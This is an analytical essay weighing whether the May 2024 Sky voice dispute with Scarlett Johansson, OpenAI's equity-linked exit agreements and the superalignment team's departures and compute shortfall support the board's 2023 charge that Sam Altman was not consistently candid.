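# The Sky voice episode as evidence that Sam Altman was not "consistently candid"

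## The board's 2023 charge and how critics revived it in May 2024

Sam Altman is the chief executive and a co-founder of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned to the job within five days. The directors gave no example, and six months later they had neither explained the charge in detail nor withdrawn it.

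In May 2024, the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, sounded like her own. Altman had asked her to voice the product and she had declined. OpenAI denied that Sky imitated her. Several commentators cited her complaint, along with other bad news about the company from the same ten days, and concluded, or at least suggested, that the directors had been right about Altman. How much the Sky episode supports that conclusion depends first on what the directors accused him of.

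### The dismissal statement

The board had more power over the business than most boards do. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. It restructured in 2019 to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board kept control. Most directors were independent, and the independent ones held no equity.

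Four directors remained on the board after the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, had held the other two seats. Brockman also lost his seat that day and quit the company in response.

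OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had completed a "deliberative review process" and concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". The directors no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company. They gave no other reason, named no occasion, subject or document, and described no harm except to their own oversight.

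The board's charge is narrower than later retellings of it. It concerns what Altman told his directors, not his honesty toward the public, the staff or anyone outside the company. "Not consistently candid" is also vague about degree, since it could equally mean outright lies or a habit of leaving out so much that the directors couldn't supervise him, even if everything he told them was true.

### Altman's return and the March 2024 review

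O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* that the directors' refusal to give specific reasons for firing Altman led to a weekend of conflict inside the company and growing pressure from its investors. On Monday 20 November, Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, moved to hire Altman and Brockman and promised to take any employee who wanted to follow them.

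Meanwhile, OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, counted signatures from more than 500 of about 700 employees that Monday, and by midweek nearly all the staff had signed. Among other things, the signatories accused the directors of failing to provide evidence for their allegations.

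Sutskever signed it too. The press had believed that he led the dismissal. Three days after the dismissal, he wrote, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do what he could to reunite it. The reversal was striking but is limited as evidence, because Sutskever did not take back what the board had said about Altman.

Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of a new board with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. In the messages OpenAI published on his return, Altman thanked Toner and McCauley for their work on the settlement and wrote that he had "zero ill will" toward Sutskever. Taylor promised an independent review, and in December a committee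 of him and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it.

WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024. According to that summary, the previous board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. The lawyers criticized the directors for acting in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They still found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

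According to the summary, WilmerHale also concluded that the November announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". So the directors' stated reason was their real reason, which makes theories of a hidden motive much less plausible. But the directors could have been sincere and still mistaken, and the summary contains no finding on whether Altman had misled anyone.

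O'Brien and Hadero, in *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, noted that the company did not release the full report. The public had only an account from a committee whose two members had joined the board in the same deal that brought Altman back. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith. In the version of the story carried by the Los Angeles Times (2024), Altman said he was "pleased this whole thing is over". He complained of people "with an agenda" who leaked information to harm the company, and he apologized for handling a dispute with one former director with too little "grace and care". The board, now with three more members, also gave Altman back his seat.

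### Ten days in May 2024

The launch of GPT-4o, a new model that let people talk with ChatGPT much as they would with a person, set off the next round of criticism. OpenAI demonstrated the model with Sky, one of five voices that ChatGPT had offered since September 2023. The demonstration reminded many listeners of *Her*, the 2013 film in which a man falls in love with an AI assistant voiced by Johansson. Altman has called it his favorite film.

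During the same days, the company lost both heads of its superalignment team, which worked on how to control future AI much more capable than today's. Reporters also obtained the exit agreement it asked departing employees to sign.

- **13 May:** OpenAI demonstrates GPT-4o, and Altman posts a single word on X: "her".
- **14 May:** Sutskever announces his departure, and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with him, follows within hours, according to Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*.
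- **17 May:** Leike writes on X that safety at OpenAI has "taken a backseat to shiny products".
- **17 May:** Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reports for Vox that departing staff can lose vested equity, meaning shares they have already earned, unless they sign away the right to criticize the company.
- **18 May:** Altman apologizes for the equity provision and writes, in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces, that OpenAI never took back anyone's equity and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have".
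- **19 May:** The company pauses Sky and attributes the voice to a different, unnamed actress in OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024).
- **20 May:** Johansson's statement to NPR, which ran in Michigan Public's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024), describes two approaches from Altman and a voice "eerily similar" to hers; Altman replies that OpenAI cast Sky's actor before any outreach to her.
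- **22 May:** The Washington Post reports that OpenAI hired Sky's actor months before Altman contacted Johansson, citing casting documents and interviews, in a story reprinted as The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*.
- **22 May:** Vox publishes a second report, with exit documents that Altman and other executives had reportedly signed, according to Gizmodo; Quartz sets them against his statement that he did not know.

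Casey Newton's column came out on 20 May, within hours of Johansson's statement, and Ed Zitron and Rani Molla published on 21 May. Axios and the legal site Lawfare followed on 22 May, the day the casting records became public. The earliest critics knew that OpenAI denied copying Johansson but had not seen the evidence behind the denial.

### What the critics argued

Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, made the most careful early version of the argument. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* argues that the company had changed since Altman's return, with the Johansson episode as the leading example. In Newton's telling, Altman asked to license her voice, she declined, and OpenAI "proceeded anyway with a voice as similar to hers as it could get". Newton suggested that the departures, the exit agreements and the end of the superalignment team might matter more than Sky.

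Newton mentioned the board's charge only in a parenthesis, calling it "worth revisiting in light of Johansson's experience with him". He did not say the directors had been vindicated. He also rejected the common belief that Altman's colleagues had wanted him out over AI safety, which is consistent with WilmerHale's findings.

Other people were less restrained, judging by Axios' *Scarlett Johansson scandal puts OpenAI's Sam Altman back in the hot seat*. The article described the board's 2023 explanation as puzzling at the time and said that "a growing chorus of critics" now felt they understood it. It did not name these critics. It listed the loss of the superalignment team and the exit agreements alongside Sky, and included OpenAI's denial and Altman's apology.

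Axios put the point about Sky differently from Newton. It stressed that OpenAI had kept insisting Sky was not modeled on Johansson without ever mentioning that Altman had twice asked her to take part. This complaint about omission would stand even if the two voices were alike purely by chance.

In *Scarlett Johansson, YouTube evasion, CEO chaos*, a list of OpenAI's recent missteps for the business site Sherwood News, Molla traced the trouble to Altman himself and quoted the board's statement in support. Molla treated the imitation as settled, saying that Johansson refused and Altman released a voice just like hers anyway.

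Zitron, a writer and persistent critic of the AI industry, relied on the Sky episode more than other critics did. In *Sam Altman Is Full Of Shit*, he asked why OpenAI kept trying to sign Johansson if it already had another actress. The likeness might be a coincidence, he reasoned, or OpenAI might have copied her voice and then sought her agreement to reduce its legal risk. He called the copying "most plausible in my opinion", citing Altman's hints around the launch and the lawsuits over OpenAI's use of other people's work. A few paragraphs later he asserted, without that qualification, that OpenAI had lied to the press.

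Zitron also cited the exit agreements, the two resignations and a rumor that the board had fired Altman for lying to it. He treated the rumored charge as one more reason to distrust Altman, whereas Newton treated Johansson's experience as a reason to find the board's charge more credible. A reader who accepted both arguments would count some of the same evidence twice.

*OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024), an essay in Lawfare, does not mention Sky. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, reinterpreted the 2023 dismissal entirely in light of who had since left the company. He conceded that in November the affair could have looked like ordinary corporate politics, with directors resenting a powerful founder. The departures of Sutskever, Leike and two members of the company's governance team, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, made that harder to believe.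 He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on the danger from AI, so people who thought that danger grave would leave only if the company had given up the work. He rejected the possibility that safety research had become obsolete, because Sutskever and Leike could then easily have moved to other well-paid work at OpenAI.

Salib's argument is also weak where it invokes the board's charge. He wrote that the directors had doubted whether Altman would candidly share "safety-relevant information". But the directors did not give safety as a reason when they announced Altman's dismissal on 17 November, and WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety had not prompted the decision. Salib's essay supports the claim in its title better than it supports any claim about what Altman told his board.

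At the opposite extreme, *OpenAI founder Sam Altman is at a reputational cross roads*, in the Australian business publication Capital Brief, opens with Sky and the post "her", which it compares to the moment when Elon Musk began to lose admirers over his insult to a cave diver. The article warns that Altman could lose the public's faith, which is separate from his directors' faith in him. A day after the casting records came out, Fortune (2024) still grouped Sky with the exit agreements and the superalignment team's missing computing power in a "laundry list of PR problems", though it cautioned that Altman's direct role in the departures was unclear.

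None of these writers set the reasoning out step by step. Assembled from Newton, Molla, Zitron and the unnamed critics in Axios, the pattern argument goes roughly like this:

1. In November 2023 the directors said that Altman was not consistently candid with them, and gave outsiders no example to judge by.
2. Altman asked Johansson for her voice and she refused. OpenAI then gave ChatGPT a voice meant to resemble hers, and denied having done so.
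3. OpenAI used employees' vested equity to keep them from criticizing it after they left, and Altman said he had not known.
4. The company promised its superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, and the team's leaders left amid complaints that it had struggled to get what it needed.
5. In all of these cases Altman, or the company under him, hid something or said one thing and did another. A person who deals this way with an actress, with employees and with the public probably deals this way with a board.
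6. So the directors' charge was probably true.

On 20 and 21 May, Altman's first request, Johansson's refusal and the post "her" were not in serious dispute, but the claim that anyone at OpenAI had chosen or shaped Sky to sound like Johansson was an inference. Newton, Molla and Zitron drew it from the order of events in her statement, the resemblance that many listeners heard, and Altman's post. The evidence against it at the time was Altman's word that the casting came first and a company blog post about the auditions, which withheld the actress's name to protect her privacy. OpenAI added the dates of Altman's approaches to that post only on 22 May, the same day that the Post published what it had found in the casting records.

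## What the records show about the Sky voice

Johansson's statement of 20 May and OpenAI's blog post on the casting, to which OpenAI added dates on 22 May, agree on most of the sequence of events. OpenAI's account starts in May 2023 with auditions Johansson had no way of knowing about, while hers starts with Altman's offer that September.

| Date | OpenAI's account | Johansson's account |
|---|---|---|
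| 10 May 2023 | Casting directors call for voice actors and get over 400 submissions within a week | Not mentioned |
| May 2023 | The casting team shortlists 14 actors and presents its favorites; OpenAI later settles on five, including Sky's | Not mentioned |
| June and July 2023 | The actors record in San Francisco | Not mentioned |
| 11 September 2023 | Altman talks with Johansson about becoming a sixth voice | In September, Altman offers to hire her to voice "the current ChatGPT 4.0 system" |
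| About 18 September 2023 | She declines through her agent | She declines "for personal reasons" |
| 25 September 2023 | OpenAI releases the five voices | Not mentioned |
| 10 May 2024 | Altman tells her team about the GPT-4o launch and asks if she might join as a future additional voice | Two days before the demonstration, Altman asks her agent whether she will reconsider |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI introduces GPT-4o | She hears the demonstration before she and Altman can talk |
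| 15 to 19 May 2024 | OpenAI discusses her concerns with her team, then pauses Sky "out of respect" for them | Her lawyers send two letters asking how OpenAI made Sky, and it "reluctantly" takes the voice down |

The main disagreement is over what Altman asked for. Johansson understood that he wanted her to be the voice of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, she would have joined Sky and the other four voices, so Sky could hardly have been her replacement. People close to Altman gave a slightly different version in The Wall Street Journal's *Behind the Scenes of Scarlett Johansson's Battle With OpenAI* (2024), saying he wanted her as an additional voice, or perhaps to promote the product. Neither side has quoted a written offer, and they may remember the same pitch differently.

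Friday 10 May was three days before the demonstration on Monday 13 May, not two, but the difference is trivial.

The Journal also dated Altman's first contact earlier than OpenAI did, though still after the recording sessions. According to its sources, he approached Johansson's agent, Bryan Lourd, in mid-August 2023 and met her in early September.

Sky's release date matters more than the points above. OpenAI released the voice in ChatGPT one week after Johansson turned Altman down and nearly eight months before she heard the demonstration. OpenAI could hardly have cast, recorded and built a substitute in a week, so Sky almost certainly existed when she refused.

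But that date also means OpenAI released Sky knowing that Johansson had said no, and it soon heard about the likeness. The Washington Post wrote that September that Sky "sounds somewhat similar to Scarlett Johansson", a line quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI asked to use Scarlett Johansson's voice* (2024). Nitasha Tiku, a Post reporter, later recalled that she told an OpenAI executive the same thing that month and asked whether it was intentional, and that he said it was not.

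### The casting records

Tiku also reported the Post's 22 May story. According to the copy in the online AI Incident Database, Sky's actress was hired in June 2023. The casting flier was for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging [and] charismatic" voices. It included no request for a Johansson soundalike. The actress's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to her client. The Post listened to brief recordings of the actress's first voice test and judged that her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

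Joanne Jang, who led work on the behavior of OpenAI's models, told the Post that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, made the decisions about the voices alone. Jang said Altman was on a world tour during much of the casting and was "not intimately involved". Murati had earlier told NPR that she "had to go and listen to Scarlett Johansson's voice" after people compared Sky to it.

The Journal also saw internal documents and described the same casting call. Its sources said that few people at OpenAI knew Altman had approached Johansson, and that some who worked directly on the voices did not know.

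In *Do Not Mess With Scarlett Johansson*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) asked separately whether OpenAI had cast the actress who voiced Sky because she sounded like Johansson, whether she had tried to mimic Johansson, whether OpenAI had adjusted the voice afterward, and whether it had trained the system on Johansson's own recordings.

If the actress already sounded like Sky at her first voice test, OpenAI did not need Johansson's recordings and had little need to adjust anything. The actress wrote that Sky was "just my natural voice" and that people close to her had never compared her to Johansson. The evidence about why OpenAI picked her is weaker. Someone choosing among auditions can favor a voice that recalls a film star without telling the agent. Mowshowitz similarly argued that with 400 auditions for five places, selection alone could produce a close match.

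There are other reasons for caution. OpenAI supplied the documents, so reporters saw what the company chose to show them. The agent spoke anonymously, citing her client's safety, and Jang worked for OpenAI. The casting directors also spoke to the Post, which provides some corroboration, but OpenAI had hired them. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* noted that nobody outside the company knew whether Altman had privately told the casting team to use Johansson as an inspiration.

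The records also mostly concern 2023, but Johansson objected to a demonstration in May 2024. OpenAI wrote that the actors had done additional work for GPT-4o's new voice features, and evidence about who was cast shows little about how OpenAI directed that work.

### How alike the voices are

NPR asked a speech lab at Arizona State University to compare Sky's voice with Johansson's. Visar Berisha's team took audio of Sky from the May demonstrations and used several AI models to score its similarity to the voices of Johansson and about 600 other professional actresses. Johansson's voice scored as more similar to Sky's than 98% of the others. The models often gave Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell higher similarity scores than Johansson.

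The 98% figure is less damning than it sounds. Two percent of 600 is 12, so about a dozen actresses in the lab's sample sounded at least as much like Sky as Johansson did. If half of OpenAI's 400 applicants were women, and they resembled that sample, about four of them would have sounded that much like Sky by chance. This is a rough estimate, and a call for warm, engaging voices may well have attracted more such women.

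The lab also found that Sky's pitch was slightly higher and its delivery more expressive, while Johansson sounded a little breathier. The estimated length of the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nasal passages that shape a voice) was the same for both. Berisha concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

The resemblance that Johansson and her friends heard was real. But a likeness score doesn't show whether someone chose the voice because it sounded like Johansson or because it was warm and husky. Listeners probably thought of her rather than Hathaway or Russell partly because she had played an AI assistant in a famous film.

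Rijul Gupta, chief executive of the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, gave an opinion more favorable to OpenAI in IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match*. His software found no evidence that Sky matched Johansson's real voice, and he thought it "very unlikely" that OpenAI had cloned her. He also said that no system is perfect and that only OpenAI knows what it trained on. His result is compatible with Berisha's, since two people can sound alike even if a detector can tell them apart. Neither test can show whether OpenAI was looking for a soundalike.

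### What Altman and OpenAI said about Sky

Altman said that OpenAI had cast Sky's actor "before any outreach" to Johansson. This is the best supported of the statements he and the company made about the voice. The Post, citing documents and interviews, reported that the actor was hired in June 2023, and OpenAI told the Journal that she was in the studio in July. The earliest reported date for Altman's approach to Johansson is mid-August.

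He also said that Sky's voice "was never intended to resemble hers". This is harder to check because it is a claim about intentions. The casting evidence supports it for the summer of 2023, but "never" also covers the months that followed. By the time OpenAI showcased Sky in May 2024, journalists had pointed out the likeness and Altman had twice asked for Johansson herself.

Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that the second approach "would have to be explained". Altman may have wanted a star for publicity, which would fit what people close to him told the Journal and would not require any plan to copy her. In *'Sky' Speaks!*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler raised the possibility that OpenAI went to Johansson because it noticed the resemblance in the finished voice. If so, Altman's claim about the casting would still be true, but his failure to mention the resemblance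 would look worse.

According to the Journal's sources, when Lourd phoned to complain, Altman was incredulous and asked whether they really thought the voice sounded like Johansson's. He kept to this position at a conference soon afterward, saying, "It's not her voice. It's not supposed to be," and adding that people would always debate whether two voices were alike.

The post "her" is hard to test for honesty because it contains no claim. Johansson took it as a hint that the similarity was intentional, and Platformer's Newton thought Altman was deliberately pointing his followers to the similarity. The innocent reading is that he meant the film's central idea, a computer that people talk to as they would to a person. He had praised *Her* in those terms the year before, calling its account of how people use AI "incredibly prophetic". BGR reported that in September 2023 he had also said the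 film inspired OpenAI "more than a little bit".

I would not be surprised if both readings were partly right.

The post shows that Altman was happy to promote the product by referring to a film that people associate with Johansson's voice, but not that he had Sky's voice made to match hers.

It also fits poorly with Murati's statement to NPR that the way OpenAI developed the technology "is not based on the movie or a sci-fi story". She and Altman could both have been telling the truth, since a film can inspire a company without being the basis for how it develops its technology. Still, someone who heard only Murati would have underestimated how much the film mattered to Altman.

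OpenAI was least candid in the first version of its blog post, on 19 May, which denied any imitation but left out Altman's approaches to Johansson. When the company added them three days later, it said only that it wanted to give more information about the timeline. The omission did not make the denial false, but it kept from readers the fact most likely to make them doubt it. OpenAI had by then been talking to Johansson's team for four days.

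OpenAI could reasonably have kept its declined offer to Scarlett Johansson private as a courtesy to her, but it did not give that reason. Its lawyers had also been guarded with her side. According to the Journal, they offered the names of the casting directors but not of the actress who voiced Sky. OpenAI published the blog post under its own name, and it is unclear whether Altman saw it beforehand.

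Mowshowitz found a further inconsistency, between Sky and OpenAI's own advice. In March 2024, OpenAI wrote about Voice Engine, its tool for generating synthetic speech, and recommended a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. Mowshowitz argued that Johansson should have been the first name on such a list. Sky was voiced by a consenting actress using her natural voice, so it did not clearly breach the recommendation. But OpenAI used Sky even though it had evidently thought about accidental or deliberate likenesses two months before the demonstration.

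### Midler v. Ford and the lawsuit that did not follow

In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a seller commits a tort, or civil wrong, in California by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Ford's advertising agency had hired one of Bette Midler's former backup singers to imitate her. The court treated this as taking part of Midler's identity, even though the voice in the commercial was the backup singer's own.

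Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, told the Post that Johansson might have a strong case on this precedent. But the facts differ in important ways. Ford's agency approached Midler's manager first, was refused, and then told the replacement to "sound as much as possible like the Bette Midler record". OpenAI hired its actress before Altman approached Johansson, and no comparable instruction has come to light. The Midler court also declined to say that every imitation of a voice is unlawful. Humphrey thought a jury would probably have to decide whether people could identify Sky as Johansson.

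Johansson appears never to have sued. The Irish Times' *Karen Hao on AI tech bosses* (2025) credited her and "a phalanx of lawyers" with defeating OpenAI, but mentioned no lawsuit. A lawsuit could have forced OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the voices, and Siegler thought the company had good reason to fear that. Without a lawsuit, the public evidence about intent comes largely from OpenAI and the people it hired.

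"It was crazy. I was so angry," Johansson told the New York Times in July 2024, as quoted by The Independent. When asked whether Altman would make a good Marvel villain, she said he might, "maybe with a robotic arm", according to Berger (2024), in *Black Widow Scarlett Johansson bites back, says OpenAI's billionaire CEO Sam Altman*. Her quoted remarks are about how the affair felt and the dangers of deepfakes, and add no evidence about how OpenAI made Sky.

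### Who corrected the story

Some writers changed their accounts when the casting records came out. John Gruber admitted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Shows Records and Plays Recordings for Washington Post* (2024) that he had suspected OpenAI of training Sky on Johansson's recordings. He wrote that the Post's report seemed to clear the company of that, though not necessarily of legal liability. The AI news site The Decoder (2024) updated its story on 23 May to say that OpenAI had hired the actress months before contacting Johansson.

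Others left their accounts unchanged. Newton's column still had no correction in December 2025, and Mowshowitz's post, with its heading "Sure Looks Like OpenAI Lied", had none in July 2026. Fortune's early news story, *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel* (Gerut, 2024), still called Sky "essentially her vocal clone" in March 2026. A commentary from CASMI, a research center at Northwestern University, says that OpenAI "functionally stole" from Johansson.

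TechRadar has published conflicting accounts of the Sky voice. In May 2024, it covered the Post's findings under the headline *The ChatGPT 'Sky' assistant wasn't a deliberate copy of Scarlett Johansson's voice*, attributing the claim to OpenAI. In August 2026, a different writer referred to OpenAI's "impersonation" of the actress in *When I heard the released demo, I was shocked, angered*, and wrote that after she declined, "Altman pushed on with a voice, dubbed 'Sky'". OpenAI did go ahead with Sky after she declined, but the available evidence indicates that it had recorded the voice before Altman asked her.

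## The exit agreements and the superalignment departures

The exit agreements are a better test of Altman's candor than the Sky dispute, which depends on what people at OpenAI privately intended and has left few relevant documents. Altman said publicly that he had not known about a contract term, and a reporter then obtained papers with his signature that contained such a term.

### How the exit agreement worked

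Kelsey Piper wrote both of Vox's reports on the agreements. OpenAI's staff often get most of their expected pay as equity, in the form of units, and they tend to think of vested units as being as much theirs as salary already in the bank. According to the documents that Vox obtained, leaving the company went like this:

1. OpenAI sent the departing employee a letter saying that anyone with vested units had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep them.
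2. A release of claims normally just waives the right to sue. OpenAI's version also barred the employee from criticizing the company, for life, and from telling anyone that the agreement existed.
3. The employee got nothing new in return. The only "consideration", the legal term for what a party receives under a contract, was the equity they had already earned.
4. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all of it.

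In practice people could have much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

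When one man turned down the first agreement and went to a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat. If he didn't sign, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional company-run sales in which holders can sell private shares for cash. Shares that can't be sold are not worth much, but OpenAI could still truthfully say it had not taken them.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement. According to Fortune (2024), he joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024 because he no longer believed it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He confirmed publicly that by not signing he had given up what Piper described as probably a huge sum of money.

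It is less clear that OpenAI ever took Kokotajlo's equity. If the 60 days ran from his departure, they had not expired on 18 May, when Altman wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity. Both men could have been telling the truth, but Kokotajlo had to assume the money was gone when he made his decision.

The agreement also makes it hard to infer anything from former employees' silence after Altman's dismissal. People who stood to lose their savings by criticizing OpenAI, and who could not explain why they were quiet, would have kept quiet whether or not they believed the board. Three days after Altman apologized, some of Fortune's sources for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) still wanted anonymity because they worried about their equity.

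### What Altman signed

In the post of 18 May in which he wrote that he "did not know this was happening", Altman also acknowledged "a provision about potential equity cancellation" in the exit documents. He said that it should never have been there and called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai". Vox published these documents four days later:

| Document | Relevant terms | Who signed it |
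|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Departing staff must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| Exit agreement | Nondisparagement and secrecy, in exchange only for equity that has already vested | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Incorporation papers of the holding company for OpenAI's equity, 10 April 2023 | Vested equity disappears if a former employee does not sign a release within 60 days; OpenAI can cut the equity of anyone it fires to zero and decide who may sell | Sam Altman |

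Altman's signature shows that he formally approved papers giving OpenAI these powers, thirteen months before he said he had not known. That makes him responsible for them, as he had already more or less conceded ("this is on me"). The signature does not show that he read the clauses, understood how his staff would use them, or remembered them a year later, since chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. Kwon also told employees that the provision dated from 2019, so the 2023 papers may have repeated old wording.

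However, the clauses appeared in several passages and concerned the largest part of many employees' pay, so they were not routine. Piper wrote that it was "hard to understand" how the executives could have signed such papers without realizing what was going on. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* went further, concluding that the documents "suggest Altman did know".

Altman's wording is also ambiguous. By "this" he may have meant that the provision existed, which is how Vox read him, or that OpenAI was using it to threaten departing staff. His signature is strong evidence that he knew about the provision but little evidence that he knew about the threats, since other executives signed the papers that departing staff received. "Happening" fits a practice better than a clause, but the rest of the post is about the clause, so Vox's reading seems more natural.

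It seems more likely than not that Altman had a chance to learn of the provision before he wrote the post, but it is quite uncertain whether he had it in mind at the time.

Kwon's position is harder to explain than Altman's, because the letter he signed states the threat in a single sentence. In a message to employees that leaked to Vox, he wrote that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier and that the delay "is on me". So at least some people at OpenAI knew about the provision for weeks before Vox exposed it. Altman did not say in his post when he had found out.

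The most direct accusation has come from Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher and one of twelve former employees who asked in April 2025 to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Markov stated in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement". According to Futurism, that was at an all-hands meeting shortly before Vox published the signed papers, where Altman denied knowing of the clause.

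If that account is right, Markov can testify to what Altman told the staff, but his conclusion that it was a lie appears to rest on the same signature everyone else has seen. By then Markov had moved to Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, though he told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on what he said about Altman.

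OpenAI also did not explain the signature when Vox asked. Piper asked how the clauses had got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, and Kwon replied that the company was "sorry for the distress this has caused". OpenAI did not respond when asked whether the papers contradicted Altman's public statements.

The company's answer about the money was firmer. Like Altman, it denied ever having canceled vested equity and promised not to. People close to OpenAI told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When she asked a spokesperson about that, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." Vox reported threats but no case in which OpenAI had carried one out, so the statement may well be accurate. But it doesn't address the complaint, because a believable threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out.

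On 22 May OpenAI said it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed, except where the obligation was mutual. It said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". Piper called this a huge step forward from Altman's apology, but noted that OpenAI had not promised to let people sell their shares regardless of what they signed or said. A spokesperson told her only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change.

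### Why Sutskever and Leike left

Neither head of the superalignment team publicly accused Altman of dishonesty when leaving. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence "that is both safe and beneficial". This is weak evidence that he trusted Altman, because he had compiled a secret memo accusing Altman of lying. Tech Brew described the memo in its summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation.

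Sutskever's resignation is also weak evidence against Altman. Kahn reported that Sutskever never returned to work after Altman was reinstated and had no part in directing the team after November. His departure in May formalized a break that had happened six months earlier. Counting both his vote to fire Altman and his resignation as evidence would mostly count the same disagreement twice.

Leike explained his departure in a thread that Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quoted. He wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for his research, but that he had long disagreed with its leaders about "core priorities" and had reached a "breaking point". In recent months, he said, his team had been "sailing against the wind" and at times "struggling for compute" (computing power). He ended by telling OpenAI's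 employees that he was counting on them to change its culture, according to Goldman (2024).

These are serious complaints, but they are about what OpenAI's leaders valued. A chief executive can be candid about preferring products to safety research. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and promised to "keep elevating our safety work". They also publicly described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about controlling future ones, though Leike may have thought this approach was wrong.

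Two other departing employees came somewhat closer to discussing candor. Kokotajlo told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership", but he went on to talk about their ability to handle powerful AI responsibly, not their honesty. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who announced on 22 May that she had quit, said OpenAI needed to improve its transparency, along with its decision-making, accountability, documentation and policy enforcement. She seems to have been criticizing how the company was run.

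### The promise of 20% of computing power

The departures bear on candor mainly because of a promise OpenAI made when it announced the superalignment team in July 2023. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This covered only compute the company had secured by that month, and the announcement gave no schedule within those four years.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to this. It got a much smaller share of the regular computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati took part in the decisions, according to the same sources. Kahn's article does not name Altman among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not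 respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The team, which had about 25 members left at the end, still did some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One source said the shortage of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting chips began. Five said it got worse after the board's fight with Altman in November 2023, and sources said that without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough influence to win arguments over chips. One said the team had been short of chips from the start.

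The timing matters because the pledge was dishonest only if, in July 2023, OpenAI's leaders did not mean to keep it or knew that they couldn't. If the shortage mostly followed Sutskever's fall, a change of priorities explains it well enough, but if the team was short from its first weeks, it is easier to suspect that nobody senior had ever taken the 20% seriously. Kahn's article contains no direct evidence of what Altman intended. The 2023 board can't have had much of this in mind when it dismissed him, since the pledge was only four months old.

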